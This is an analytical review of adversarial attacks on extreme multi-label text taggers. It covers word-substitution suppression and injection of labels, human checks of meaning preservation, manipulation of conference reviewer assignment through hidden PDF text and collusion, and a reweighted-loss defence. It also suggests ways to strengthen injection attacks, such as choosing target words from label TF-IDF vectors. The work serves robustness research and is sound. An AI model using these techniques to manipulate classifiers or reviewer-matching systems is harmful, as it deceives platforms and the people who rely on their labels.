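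Morris and colleagues tested how success rates change when human judgement determines which edits an attack may use. They first took 100 successful edits from each combination of attack and dataset and collected ten ratings per edit. Raters saw both texts and scored the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and an older genetic attack averaged 2.70, both well below the 4 that Morris and colleagues required.

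The wording of the question put to human raters matters. Morris and colleagues argue that people call two passages "similar" when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. Asking raters whether two texts are similar would thus have much the same weakness as an automatic similarity score.

They then used further ratings to set stricter limits for TextFooler. A replacement needed a word-vector similarity of at least 0.9 to the original word, and the edited passage needed a similarity of at least 0.98 to the original passage. A grammar checker also had to find no new errors. Passage similarity was measured with a BERT-based encoder, so the 0.98 threshold isn't directly comparable with Qaraei and Babbar's 0.8 on USE. The table gives the results against BERT. In SNLI and MNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

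| Dataset | Success, original limits (%) | Success, strict limits (%) | Success, strict limits without the word check (%) | Meaning rating, original / strict limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0 | 13.9 | 87.1 | 3.41 / 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2 | 5.3 | 74.6 | 3.05 / 3.94 |
| MR | 86.6 | 10.6 | 52.9 | 3.37 / 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5 | 7.2 | 69.8 | – |
| MNLI | 95.1 | 14.8 | 82.7 | – |

The word check caused most of the fall in the attack's success rate. Without it, the attack still succeeded on 53% to 87% of texts, despite a strict passage threshold and a grammar checker. The XMTC attack has no word check.

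These figures don't predict how far the XMTC success rates would fall. TextFooler has to change many more words than a suppression attack does, so strict limits hinder it more. The limits may also reject harmless edits, such as the one to the shorthand article. Some errors remain even under strict limits. Changing "film" to "films" in a negative review, an edit much like "death" to "deaths", made BERT classify the review as positive.

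### Checks from 2025 and 2026

*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest recent warning about masked language models. Its attack uses RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, to suggest replacements, and it can also delete words. The attack fooled misinformation classifiers more than 99% of the time. On the fact-checking texts, its edits scored 0.81 to 0.84 out of 1 on an automatic measure of preserved meaning. However, human judges at the 2024 CheckThat! evaluation lab found that only 7% of a sample of its edits kept the original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsensical.

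Fazla and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa's suggestions caused many of the changes in meaning and that deletions caused much of the nonsense. Only the problem with suggestions would affect the XMTC attack, which doesn't delete words. The sample was also unusually hard. All of it came from the fact-checking data, where changing one name can alter a claim but not its topic, and 96% came from attacks on a model that adversarial training had made more resistant.

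Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, ran a test more relevant to tagging. They checked whether the language model GPT-4o still chose the true label for edited texts that had fooled a BERT classifier.

| Dataset | Words changed (%) | USE similarity | GPT-4o chose the true label, original / edited (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR (short film reviews) | 14.0 | 0.85 | 91.5 / 66.2 |
| AG's News (topics) | 14.3 | 0.85 | 89.4 / 87.4 |
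| Yelp (business reviews) | 8.2 | 0.93 | 98.4 / 94.7 |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 4.2 | 0.97 | 93.3 / 91.9 |

MR and AG's News both have an average USE similarity of 0.85, but GPT-4o's agreement with the true label fell by 25 points on MR and by two on AG's News. The average similarity therefore doesn't show whether the edited texts kept their labels. Some of the difference in agreement may come from selection, because texts that fool BERT may have been harder to classify before they were edited.

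Ten volunteers also labelled 50 edited reviews from MR and 50 from IMDB. They chose the true label 70.4% of the time on MR and 90.6% on IMDB. These results are close to GPT-4o's, although the edits came from runs with a larger query budget. Guo and colleagues don't report how the volunteers did on the original reviews.

The AG's News result is encouraging for attacks on topic labels, but the dataset's four topics are very broad. A football match report contains many signs of *sports*, whereas the switch listing has few signs of *motion-activated switches*. An earlier human test on the same dataset, in *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022), was less favourable. Volunteers' labels matched the true topic for 77% of edited news texts, although only 6.2% of the words had been changed.

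Attacks can preserve labels better than this. *Q-FAKER* (2025) generates adversarial sentences with a language model and tests them on tasks such as detecting toxic text. Four people judged 50 pairs of texts from each of two datasets. Their accuracy was 0.84 on the originals and 0.82 on the edited texts in the first dataset, and 0.97 on the originals and 0.94 on the edited texts in the second.

Asking only whether an edited text stays on topic can miss edits that make a specific label wrong. In *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026), which studies rewrites meant to evade detectors of AI-written text, three annotators checked 300 pairs and found at least 92% of the rewrites fluent and faithful to the topic. The edited switch listing might pass such a test because it is still about electrical equipment.

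### What to ask annotators

In a fair test for XMTC, annotators would see only the edited text and judge whether the target label applies to it, with "can't tell" as a possible answer. Other annotators would answer the same question about the original, because the datasets' own tags are too unreliable to serve as a baseline. The test should also include texts to which the label plainly doesn't apply, to catch annotators who say yes to everything. Specialised labels such as *selinux* need annotators who know the subject.

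Two recent studies used procedures that would suit a test of whether edited text still deserves its label. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025) had two annotators answer reading-comprehension questions from altered passages, and a third settle disagreements. *TextCloak* (2026), which alters texts to protect them from unauthorised use in training, used three people and three language models as judges. It hid which method had produced each text and randomised the order of the clean and altered versions. In an XMTC test, language models could judge more documents if their answers agreed with people's on a sample.

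The test would need at most 3,000 answers, with up to three annotators judging each text in a set of 100 successful edits from each of five frequency groups, plus the originals. This would cost $180 at the $0.06 per rating that Morris and colleagues paid, although long documents and specialist annotators would cost more.

The results should be separate for rare and common labels, because the rate of real errors is

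$$\text{error rate} = \text{success rate} \times \text{share of successful edits that leave the label correct}$$

Suppose an attack removes 95% of rare target labels and 65% of common ones, and the label is still correct after 60% of the successful edits for rare labels and 95% for common ones. Counting only removals where the label is still correct, the error rates would be 57% for rare labels and 62% for common ones. In this invented example, rare labels are easier to remove, but the tagger makes slightly fewer real errors on them.

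## Injecting a label: lower success rates and the reasons for them

Adding a wrong label is much harder for this attack than removing a correct one. Removal succeeded in 84% to 97% of attacks. When Qaraei and Babbar used the same greedy search to bring a chosen wrong label into the top five, it succeeded in 37% to 49% of attacks on Wikipedia-31K and in fewer than 2% on AmazonCat-13K. They then limited the attack to documents on a subject related to the target label, which raised the success rate a great deal on AmazonCat-13K and very little on Wikipedia-31K.

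Each cell in the table gives the success rate and then the change rate, both in per cent.

| Tagger and dataset | Any document, ranked words | Related document, random words | Related document, ranked words |
|---|---|---|---|
| APLC-XLNet, Wikipedia-31K | 49.09 / 3.77 | 46.29 / 3.81 | 53.70 / 3.39 |
| APLC-XLNet, AmazonCat-13K | 1.67 / 7.35 | 8.14 / 6.67 | 16.29 / 5.27 |
| AttentionXML, Wikipedia-31K | 36.53 / 3.31 | 34.00 / 4.31 | 38.00 / 3.41 |
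| AttentionXML, AmazonCat-13K | 1.95 / 4.39 | 6.36 / 5.80 | 12.06 / 5.20 |

Injecting a label also takes larger edits. On AmazonCat-13K, it changes 11 to 18 words of an average product text, compared with about five for removing a label.

The figures come from the journal version. In the preprint, Qaraei and Babbar have the two APLC-XLNet results the other way round, with 1.67% for Wikipedia-31K and 49.09% for AmazonCat-13K. The journal's order is more believable because AttentionXML is far harder to attack on AmazonCat-13K in both versions, and there is no obvious reason for APLC-XLNet to show the reverse.

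Injecting a label is probably easier on Wikipedia-31K for the same reason that suppressing one is. The labels in its top-five lists tend to have lower probabilities, so a new label needs a lower score to enter the list.

Neither version gives the number of documents behind these rates. Qaraei and Babbar drew the same number from every frequency bin, limited by the bin with the fewest eligible documents, so the samples may have been small. Rates of 53.70% and 46.29% would match 29 and 25 successes out of 54 documents, if the digits were cut off instead of rounded, but multiples of 54 fit just as well. Even with 1,000 documents per row, chance could easily produce AttentionXML's 1.5-point gain on Wikipedia-31K. The gains on AmazonCat-13K are too large to be explained by chance, unless the samples there were tiny.

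### How the related documents were chosen

To find documents related to a target label, Qaraei and Babbar first grouped the labels into clusters. They represented each training document i by its TF-IDF vector xᵢ, which has one number for every word in the vocabulary. The number is high if the word is frequent in that document and rare in the rest of the collection. The vector for a label l is the sum of the vectors of all the training documents that have it:

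$$\hat{z}_l = \sum_{i:\ l \in Y(S_i)} x_i$$

Labels whose documents use the same words get similar vectors. The clustering method, published by Prabhu and colleagues in 2018, splits the labels into two equal groups, keeping labels with similar vectors together, and then keeps halving each group until the groups are small. Qaraei and Babbar set the minimum cluster size at three labels. Eleven rounds of halving would divide the 13,330 labels of AmazonCat-13K into 2,048 clusters of six or seven, which matches the two examples they print. One of these contains *sailing*, *water sports*, *ships*, *canoeing*, *solo travel*, *transportation* and *canada*.

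If the target is *canoeing*, a product is eligible for the attack when *canoeing* isn't one of its true labels, the tagger doesn't already return *canoeing* in the top five, and at least one of the other six labels in the cluster is a true label of the product.

A cluster reflects shared vocabulary more than shared meaning, so a guidebook to Toronto with the label *canada* would count as related to *canoeing*. In the formal definition, the eligible documents also come from the training set. If Qaraei and Babbar followed it literally, they attacked texts on which the tagger had been trained not to predict the target label, which could have made injection harder.

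Choosing related documents makes errors harder to measure, because the human tags are incomplete and some of the labels counted as wrong actually apply. A kayak labeled *canoeing* but not *water sports* would be eligible for an attack that adds *water sports*, and a successful attack would improve the tagger's list. This is likely to happen more often the closer a document is to the target label, so some of the extra successes may not be errors.

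### On AmazonCat-13K, the document matters more than the word

The middle column of the results comes from an attack that picks random positions in related documents but still uses the best of BERT's suggestions for each position.

On AmazonCat-13K, attacks at random positions in related documents succeeded much more often than attacks at ranked positions in arbitrary documents (8.14% against 1.67% for APLC-XLNet, and 6.36% against 1.95% for AttentionXML). Ranking the positions in related documents roughly doubled the success rate for both models. When positions were ranked, using related instead of arbitrary documents multiplied the rate by almost ten for APLC-XLNet and by six for AttentionXML. Qaraei and Babbar report a gain from clustering of between 1.5 and 10 percentage points, but in their table it reaches 14.6 points for APLC-XLNet on AmazonCat-13K.

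Injecting a label is probably easier when the document is related to it, for two reasons. The label starts nearer to the top five, because the text already contains some words the tagger associates with it. BERT is also more likely to suggest useful words, since its suggestions have to fit the surrounding text. For example, BERT may well suggest "boat" or "canoe" for a masked noun in a description of a sail, but it won't in a description of a printer.

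On Wikipedia-31K, random positions in related articles did about three points worse for each tagger than ranked positions in arbitrary articles. Given the possible sample sizes, the safest conclusion is that neither choice made much difference there.

A real attacker may also be unable to choose the document. A seller who wants her own product in a particular category can't swap that product for one that is easier to move, so her chance of success depends mostly on how close the product already is to the category.

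### What the low similarity scores mean

In Qaraei and Babbar's injection attacks, the average USE similarity between original and edited texts was at most 0.30, compared with 0.67 to 0.83 for ranked suppression. They take this low similarity as further evidence that the taggers are highly robust to injection, since their method has difficulty generating such examples.

But these averages probably count every failed attack as zero, as the suppression averages seem to. That would explain the 0.00 for both taggers on arbitrary AmazonCat-13K documents, where the edits changed few of the words.

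The change rates, by contrast, seem to cover only successful attacks. A failed attack continues until it reaches the limit on changed words, which was 10% in the suppression experiments. Assuming the same limit applied here, the change rate for APLC-XLNet would be above 9.8% if it included the 98% of attacks that failed, or below 0.2% if those failures counted as zero. The published 7.35% is therefore possible only if it covers successful attacks alone. In the preprint's pseudocode, a failed suppression attack returns no text to compare with the original, so its similarity could easily have been recorded as zero. Qaraei and Babbar don't explain in either version how they calculated the averages, so this remains an inference.

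If failed attacks are counted as having zero similarity, dividing the average similarity by the success rate gives the average for successful attacks. The suppression results can be used to check this. Their published similarities range from 0.39 to 0.83 across the eight combinations of tagger, dataset and word choice, and the attacks that failed most often have the low values. After division, all eight lie between 0.77 and 0.86, as expected if most of the original variation came from failures.

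In the next table, each cell gives the published similarity for injection and then the result of the division.

| Tagger and dataset | Any document, ranked words | Related document, random words | Related document, ranked words |
|---|---|---|---|
| APLC-XLNet, Wikipedia-31K | 0.20 / 0.41 | 0.25 / 0.54 | 0.30 / 0.56 |
| APLC-XLNet, AmazonCat-13K | 0.00 / unclear | 0.05 / 0.61 | 0.11 / 0.68 |
| AttentionXML, Wikipedia-31K | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.18 / 0.53 | 0.21 / 0.55 |
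| AttentionXML, AmazonCat-13K | 0.00 / unclear | 0.04 / 0.63 | 0.08 / 0.66 |

How to read the two unclear cells depends on whether Qaraei and Babbar rounded or truncated their values. If they rounded, 0.00 stands for anything below 0.005, and the successful edits had an average similarity below 0.30 for APLC-XLNet and 0.26 for AttentionXML, which still seems too low for such small edits. If they truncated, 0.00 could stand for anything below 0.01, and the limits would be 0.60 and 0.51, in line with the other cells.

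The division also helps resolve another discrepancy: the similarity for AttentionXML on related Wikipedia-31K articles is 0.12 in the preprint and 0.21 in the journal. After division, 0.12 would become 0.32, while 0.21 becomes 0.55, close to APLC-XLNet's 0.56. The preprint's figure looks like a typo with two digits swapped.

Most of the apparent damage to the texts may therefore just reflect the low success rate, in which case it adds little evidence of robustness. Some of the damage is real, though, because even after division, successful injections score between 0.41 and 0.68, well below successful suppressions. On Wikipedia-31K they also score lower when the document has no known connection with the target label, which makes sense because the edits have to move a text further from its original subject to add an unrelated label.

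### Is injection hard, or only hard for this search?

Qaraei and Babbar attribute the low success rates to the size of the vocabulary. An attacker who wants to remove a label only has to find the words in the document that support it, while one who wants to add a label has to find supporting words in the whole language and work them into the text. The two tasks do differ in this way, but the search they used never looks through the vocabulary for such words, so its failures are weak evidence of how hard those words are to find.

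In an invented example, an attacker wants to add the label *canoeing* to a product listing that reads "A waterproof bag that keeps your phone dry at the beach". The search masks each word in turn and checks whether the score for *canoeing* rises. Masking "phone" might raise the score slightly, because the word suggests electronics, and that would put "phone" at the top of the ranking. BERT then proposes words that fit the gap, such as "camera" or "towel", without any information about the target label.

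"Beach" would be a better word to replace, because "lake" or "river" would fit in its place. But "beach" already raises the *canoeing* score a little, so masking it would lower the score and put the word at the bottom of the ranking. The most direct edit would be to add "or in your canoe" at the end, but the search only replaces single words.

The ranking doubled the success rate on related AmazonCat-13K products, so words that make a label less likely are evidently worth replacing. But editing other words can also help, and BERT's suggested replacements for the ranked words may include none that support the target label.

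Supporting words may not be hard to find. Qaraei and Babbar built a TF-IDF vector for each label, which is a weighted list of the words in that label's documents. They used these vectors only to choose documents, but an attacker could also use them to find words with a high weight for *canoeing* and a low weight for competing labels. Someone without the training data could compile a similar list from the products that the shop already files under *canoeing*.

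Adding a particular label is also harder when it starts far down the ranking. Adding some wrong label is easy, since suppression often does so as a side effect. For the shorthand article, for example, replacing one word brought *history* into the top five. Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern with images, where attacks succeeded less often when the chosen labels had low initial scores.

The search uses only the target label's own score, so it can also miss edits that would move the target from sixth place to fifth by lowering the score of the label above it. Qaraei and Babbar don't report their targets' starting ranks, so readers can't tell how many failures were near misses.

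The journal version's conclusion leaves open whether XMTC models can be attacked efficiently by targeting wrong labels. That fits the evidence better than the claim of high robustness does, because the taggers resisted only one search, which was poorly suited to the task.

### Choosing a reviewer for a conference paper

Attacks on a closely related task succeed much more often. Large conferences use software to match submitted papers with reviewers who know the subject. The reviewers act as labels, and the software assigns each paper to the few with the highest scores. In *No more Reviewer #2*, Eisenhofer, Quiring and colleagues (2023) edited papers so that the software would assign a particular reviewer or avoid one, which correspond to injecting and suppressing a label.

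Eisenhofer and colleagues attacked Autobid, an open-source system that represents a text as a mixture of topics, where each topic is a set of word probabilities. A reviewer's score for a paper is the dot product of two such mixtures, one for the paper and one for the reviewer's own publications. The simulated conference had 165 reviewers and assigned five to each paper. Using 32 real papers, they tried to select reviewers initially ranked sixth to tenth and to reject reviewers initially ranked in the top five.

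Their search begins with the words that the XMTC attack never looks for. For a reviewer r, it estimates how strongly each word w points to that reviewer by combining the probability of the word in each topic t with the weight of the topic for the reviewer:

$$Q_r(w) \propto \sum_t P(w \mid t)\, P(t \mid r)$$

It then discards words that also point to competing reviewers nearby in the ranking, because adding those would raise the competitors' scores too. From the words that remain, it tries additions to the paper, and it also tries removing words that favour the competitors. It keeps several promising versions at once and judges each by a loss that depends on both the rank and the score of the chosen reviewer:

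$$\ell = \text{rank} \times (1 - \text{score})$$

With full access to the reviewer-assignment system, Eisenhofer and colleagues' attack succeeded 99.7% of the time across three goals: selecting a reviewer, rejecting one, and replacing one with another. Selecting a reviewer took a median of 704 word changes and rejecting one took 1,032, or about 9% and 13% of an average paper. Adding a reviewer was therefore easier than removing one, the opposite of the XMTC result. They explain that a high-scoring reviewer shares many topics with others near the top, so lowering that reviewer's score without affecting theirs is hard. Finding topics that favour a reviewer who is not yet on the list is easier.

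These results depend heavily on hidden text. The 99.7% comes from attacks that could add any word to a layer of the PDF that the software reads but people can't see. When Eisenhofer and colleagues allowed only changes to the visible text, the success rate fell to 40.75%, even though they tested only targets that needed at most 1,000 word changes. The visible changes could include up to 30 added references, 25 synonyms, 20 spelling mistakes and about ten requested words worked into generated sentences. Quadrupling these limits raised the rate to 67.13%. Both figures combine the three goals, so they don't measure how often visible edits alone could select a reviewer.

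The attack also worked without access to the real system. Eisenhofer and colleagues trained substitute models on publications by the same reviewers and edited papers until the attack worked on all the substitutes. Up to 90% of attempts to select a reviewer succeeded on the real system, as did up to 81% of attempts to reject one. Using eight substitutes instead of one raised the median number of changed words from 1,990 to 7,556, nearly the length of an average paper, so this version also relied on hidden text.

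In a small test, visible changes were hard to notice. Twenty-one security researchers each reviewed one paper, and 12 of the papers had been edited. After learning that their paper might have been manipulated, the researchers flagged one of the 12 edited papers and two of the nine originals as suspicious.

### How far the comparison carries over to tagging

Choosing among 165 reviewers is a much smaller problem than choosing among 13,330 labels, and a reviewer in tenth place needs to move up only five places. Autobid also ignores word order, so a word in the reference list counts as much as one in the abstract. AttentionXML and APLC-XLNet take context into account and process only the beginning of a long text, so references added at the end might have no effect.

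Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah (2024), in *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions*, tested a case closer to XMTC in scale. Using data on 7,900 reviewers and 3,218 papers from the machine learning conference NeurIPS 2023, they attacked SPECTER, a neural network that compares a submission's title and abstract with those of a reviewer's past papers. The attack used only visible text and moved a chosen reviewer from 101st place into the top five about 92% of the time. The submission's author could add up to ten keywords and usually one sentence related to the reviewer's work, or up to three sentences when a person checked the result.

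The 92% success rate depends on help from the colluding reviewer. Many conferences let reviewers choose which of their papers the software uses. In 41% of cases, a reviewer ranked 101st reached the top five by keeping only the paper most similar to the submission, before the author changed a word. When the profile contained several papers, the full attack succeeded 49% of the time if the software used the highest similarity to any of them, and 32% if it used the average. Hsieh and colleagues also assume that the attackers have the exact model, which is public. A seller who rewrites a product description can't redefine the category she wants to enter, so the 32% and 49% are better guides to tagging than the 92%.

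Even these lower rates are higher than those of the XMTC attack on AmazonCat-13K, although the reviewer started outside the top 100. Injection can therefore be practical against a neural model with thousands of competing reviewers, when the attacker can add words chosen for the target. But a reviewer ranked 101st out of 7,900 is still in the top 1.3%, so the reviewer and the paper already had something in common, much like a product that shares a cluster with the target label.

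Adding words to a text can make the injected label correct, and the label counts as an error only if it is still wrong for the edited text. The easiest way to add *canoeing* is to write about canoes. If the listing for the waterproof bag says that it keeps a phone dry "at the beach or in your canoe", a shopper could reasonably expect to find it under *canoeing*. Attacks on reviewer assignment mostly avoid this problem because the goal there is a particular assignment, whether or not that reviewer would be a reasonable choice. For tagging, annotators would have to confirm that the target label still doesn't apply after the edit. Qaraei and Babbar print no injected text in either version of their paper, so readers can't check any examples.

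## Defence by giving rare labels more weight in training

Rare labels are the easiest to suppress, and the only defence Qaraei and Babbar tested is meant to protect them. They retrained both taggers with a reweighted loss, which penalises errors on the positive examples of rare labels more heavily, then repeated the suppression attack. The loss came from earlier work unrelated to security. Qaraei, Schultheis and colleagues (2021) proposed it in *Convex Surrogates for Unbiased Loss Functions in Extreme Classification With Missing Labels* to improve accuracy when human taggers overlook labels and most labels have few training documents.

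### The two factors

Both taggers normally train with binary cross-entropy, which adds up a penalty for every label. The reweighted version multiplies part of that penalty by two factors, C and W:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_j \left[ C_j W_j\, y_j \log \hat{y}_j + (1-y_j)\log(1-\hat{y}_j) \right]$$

Here y is 1 if the document has label j and 0 if it doesn't, and ŷ is the tagger's probability for that label. The first term penalises a low probability for a label the document has, and the second penalises a high probability for one it lacks. The weighting changes only the first term, and setting C = W = 1 gives the ordinary loss.

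W compensates for missing labels. It depends on the propensity p, which is the probability that a human tagger recorded a label that truly applies. If p is 0.5, each recorded use of the label stands for two documents that deserve it, and in the other one the ordinary loss penalises the tagger for being right. Qaraei and colleagues start from the simplest loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. For its average to come out right despite the gaps, a recorded label has to cost 1/p when the tagger misses it and 1 − 1/p when the tagger predicts it. W is the difference between the two:

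$$W = \frac{1}{p} - \left(1 - \frac{1}{p}\right) = \frac{2}{p} - 1$$

At p = 0.5, the losses are 2 and −1, so W is 3. Applying the same correction directly to cross-entropy would give a loss with no lower limit, so training could keep reducing it forever. Qaraei and colleagues therefore correct the simple loss first, then use the resulting W as a weight in cross-entropy.

C deals with imbalance. For a label with n training documents,

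$$C = \frac{1-\beta}{1-\beta^{n}}, \qquad \beta = 0.9$$

Cui and colleagues proposed this factor, C, in 2019. It is 1 divided by a discounted count of the documents with the label, in which each further document counts for β times as much as the previous one. With β set to 0.9, C is 1 for one document, about 0.15 for ten and 0.10 for a hundred, and it never falls below 0.1. Qaraei and colleagues found that a β closer to 1 could improve the scores that favour rare labels, but significantly reduced ordinary accuracy.

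They call the loss with W alone PW (propensity-weighted), and the loss with both factors PW-cb (class-balanced).

### How large the weights are

Nobody knows the true propensity of a label, so Qaraei and colleagues estimate it with a formula from Jain, Prabhu and Varma (2016), in *Extreme Multi-label Loss Functions for Recommendation, Tagging, Ranking & Other Missing Label Applications*:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + K(n+B)^{-A}}, \qquad K = (\ln N - 1)(B+1)^{A}$$

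N is the total number of training documents. Qaraei and colleagues use A = 0.55 and B = 1.5 for both AmazonCat-13K and Wikipedia-31K. These are the resulting weights for Wikipedia-31K, where N is 14,146. The last row assumes that the published frequency of *wiki*, 87%, holds for the training set.

| Label | Training documents | p | W (PW) | C | C × W (PW-cb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very rare | 1 | 0.10 | 18.1 | 1.00 | 18.1 |
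| Rare | 10 | 0.21 | 8.4 | 0.15 | 1.3 |
| Middling | 100 | 0.47 | 3.2 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| *wiki* | 12,307 | 0.93 | 1.2 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

The penalty for missing a label with one document is about 16 times the penalty for missing *wiki* under PW, and about 156 times under PW-cb. Rare labels have somewhat larger weights on AmazonCat-13K (27 for a label with one document) because the formula gives lower propensities in a larger collection.

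For a label with one training document, the formula reduces to p = 1/ln N. Taken literally, this means that a tag recorded once on Wikipedia-31K should be on nine or ten articles. The estimate depends only on how often the label occurs, so two labels with ten documents each get the same p even if taggers recorded one carefully and mostly forgot the other. *On Missing Labels, Long-Tails, and Propensities in Extreme Multi-Label Classification* (2022) accepts that the approach is theoretically sound but calls its use in recent work debatable. For defence, an inaccurate p may not matter much, because the weights only have to favour rare labels.

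Very large weights can disrupt the training of neural taggers. Qaraei and colleagues suspect this happens because all the labels share the same internal features. For these taggers, they therefore also divide every weight by the average weight over all labels. On Wikipedia-31K, the average W is at least 9, which is the value for a label with the average number of documents (8.5). W falls more and more slowly as n grows, so differences in n between labels can only raise the average. After the division, a single-document label has a PW weight of at most 2 and *wiki* has at most 0.13, so the main effect is to make common labels count for less.

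The attack study doesn't mention this division, but it describes the weights of *wiki* and *wikipedia* as tiny. Without the division, that description would fit PW-cb but not PW, which gives *wiki* a weight slightly above 1.

### What the weights do to accuracy

PSP@5 is a version of P@5 in which a correct label counts 1/p instead of 1, divided by the best possible total. A correct single-document label on Wikipedia-31K counts almost nine times as much as a correct *wiki*. Qaraei and colleagues report these results on ordinary documents:

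| Tagger and dataset | P@5 (%), normal / PW / PW-cb | PSP@5 (%), normal / PW / PW-cb |
|---|---|---|
| APLC-XLNet, Wikipedia-31K | 69.49 / 64.59 / 57.98 | 16.99 / 19.74 / 19.79 |
| APLC-XLNet, AmazonCat-13K | 64.58 / 64.23 / 64.11 | 71.35 / 72.24 / 71.69 |
| AttentionXML, Wikipedia-31K | 69.39 / 67.69 / 61.91 | 18.11 / 17.24 / 20.84 |
| AttentionXML, AmazonCat-13K | 67.30 / 66.14 / 66.75 | 76.45 / 77.63 / 78.78 |

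On AmazonCat-13K, the defence lowers P@5 by about one point or less. The drop is much larger on Wikipedia-31K. PW-cb lowers APLC-XLNet's P@5 by 11.5 points there, so an average list of five has about 0.6 fewer correct labels. For AttentionXML, PW lowers both P@5 and PSP@5, while PW-cb raises PSP@5 by 2.7 points but lowers P@5 by 7.5. The gains in PSP@5 also slightly overstate the improvement, because the metric and the loss use the same estimates of p.

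The loss adds no significant computation to training or prediction. This is an advantage over adversarial training, which would require running the attack on many training documents.

### The attack test

Qaraei and Babbar compared the normal and reweighted taggers in their larger suppression experiment, which also required a USE similarity above 0.8. For the rarest labels, reweighting lowered the success rate by between 10 and 40 percentage points, with some reduction for both taggers on both datasets. A 40-point reduction is large for a defence that needs no extra computation to run. A 10-point reduction is modest, and if it comes from Wikipedia-31K, it is close to what chance could produce with 200 documents per bin. Many attacks on rare labels probably still succeed. For example, an initial success rate of 90% for the rarest labels would fall to between 50% and 80%.

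Giving rare labels more weight made head labels on Wikipedia-31K easier to suppress. Qaraei and Babbar attribute this mostly to *wiki* and *wikipedia*, the two tags that most articles have. If they are right, these tags must have been attacked far more often than other common labels, presumably because so many documents have them. The bin of most common labels contains at least 100 labels, so if each had been equally likely to be the target, the two tags would have made up at most 2% of the attacks and could hardly have affected the result. The measured effect may therefore be a poor guide to other common labels, and removing the tag *wikipedia* from an encyclopedia's articles does little harm.

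### Which documents they attacked

Qaraei and Babbar chose documents for which the normally trained tagger had correctly returned the target label, and attacked the reweighted tagger on the same kind of document. This makes the two success rates easier to compare, but the reweighted tagger may not have returned the target label before the attack.

Neither version of the paper explains how it counts cases where the target label is missing from the tagger's list before any edit. In the preprint's pseudocode, the attack would stop after its first step and report success. If the experiments worked that way, part of the damage to head labels on Wikipedia-31K could be ordinary loss of accuracy, because a tagger that has learned to give *wiki* a low score will leave it out of many lists even when nobody edits the article. The same counting would make the defence look worse than it is for any rare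 label that the reweighted tagger missed.

The selection also leaves out the rare labels that only the reweighted tagger returns. Many of these are probably just inside the top five, where they are easy to remove. Suppose the attack removes 90 of 100 rare labels from the normal tagger's lists and 60 of the same 100 from the reweighted tagger's. If the reweighted tagger also returns 50 new rare labels and the attack removes 45 of them, the overall suppression rate for that tagger is 70%, and the improvement shrinks from 30 points to 20. The benefit to users would still be larger than the 20-point difference implies, because 45 correct rare labels would remain instead of 10.

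Qaraei and Babbar chose between PW and PW-cb separately for each tagger and dataset, based on prediction performance rather than resistance to attack. This makes the gains more credible, but the other variant might have resisted attack better. Because two taggers may have been trained with different variants, a difference between them could also come from the loss instead of the architecture.

### A bigger lead or less dependence on single words

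Reweighting could help with either suspected weakness of rare labels, by raising their scores further above the cut-off or by making those scores depend less on single words. Reducing the dependence on single words would protect the labels better, because an attacker can still push a higher score below the cut-off by replacing enough words.

In the journal version, Qaraei and Babbar write that part of the gain comes from higher scores for rare labels. A short calculation shows why one would expect this. Take a group of documents that look alike to the tagger, a share q of which have the label. If w is the total weight on positive examples, the probability ŷ that minimises the loss satisfies

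$$\ln\frac{\hat{y}}{1-\hat{y}} = \ln\frac{q}{1-q} + \ln w$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds, which is zero at a probability of 0.5 and has no upper or lower limit. For a given label, reweighting adds the same amount, ln w, to the log-odds on every document. With the PW-cb weights for Wikipedia-31K, this amount is +2.9 for a label with one training document, +0.3 for one with ten, −1.1 for one with a hundred and −2.2 for *wiki*. Dividing all the weights by their average lowers every label's log-odds equally, so it doesn't change the ranking.

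Suppose a label with one training document is in fifth place with log-odds of 0.5, and a label with a hundred is sixth with 0.2. Replacing one word lowers the rare label's log-odds by 1.0, and it drops out of the top five. After reweighting, the two labels have log-odds of 3.4 and −0.9. The same replacement still lowers the rare label's log-odds by 1.0, but at 2.4 it stays in the top five. The whole gain comes from the rare label's larger lead. If the sixth label had been equally rare, both would have moved up together and the attack would have worked as easily as before.

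The calculation describes a model that fits its data perfectly, which neither tagger does. It matches APLC-XLNet less well than the other tagger because APLC-XLNet multiplies two probabilities to score a tail label. With heavier weights, a real network could learn a rare label from more of the words in the label's few documents and so depend less on any one word, or it could memorise those documents.

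Qaraei and Babbar also measured how much the attack lowered the target label's probability. In most cases, the drop was smaller when the label was rare and the tagger had trained on a reweighted loss. This could be due to a higher starting probability rather than lower sensitivity to the words, because the same change in log-odds moves a probability less when it is near 0 or 1. A fall of 2 in log-odds takes a label from 0.50 to 0.12, a loss of 0.38, but takes another from 0.95 to 0.72, a loss of 0.23.

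Measuring how far an attack lowers a label's log-odds would help explain why weighting protects rare labels. An even simpler check would be to keep the normal tagger, add ln w to each label's log-odds after training, where w is the label's weight, and attack the result. If this gave the same protection as retraining with weights, the benefit would come entirely from the higher log-odds before the attack, and users could get it without retraining.

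### Injection may become easier

Qaraei and Babbar tested the reweighted taggers only against suppression. If reweighting raises a rare label's score on every document, including those where the label is wrong, it should also make the label easier to inject. This is a deduction from the calculation above, and they did not test it in either version of the paper.

Suppose an attacker wants to add a wrong label that has only one training document and log-odds of −4.5. The label in fifth place has a hundred training documents and log-odds of 0.5, so the attacker has to close a gap of 5.0. After reweighting, the wrong label has log-odds of −1.6 and the fifth-place label −0.6, so the gap is only 1.0. The log-odds of common labels would fall, making those labels harder to inject.

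The accuracy results give this some support. PW-cb lowered APLC-XLNet's P@5 on unedited Wikipedia-31K documents, so that on average about 0.6 more of the five returned labels counted as wrong. Some of those labels may be correct but missing from the human tags, which is the situation the loss was meant to handle. Others are probably rare labels that the extra weight wrongly pushed into the top five, and more like them will rank just below it.

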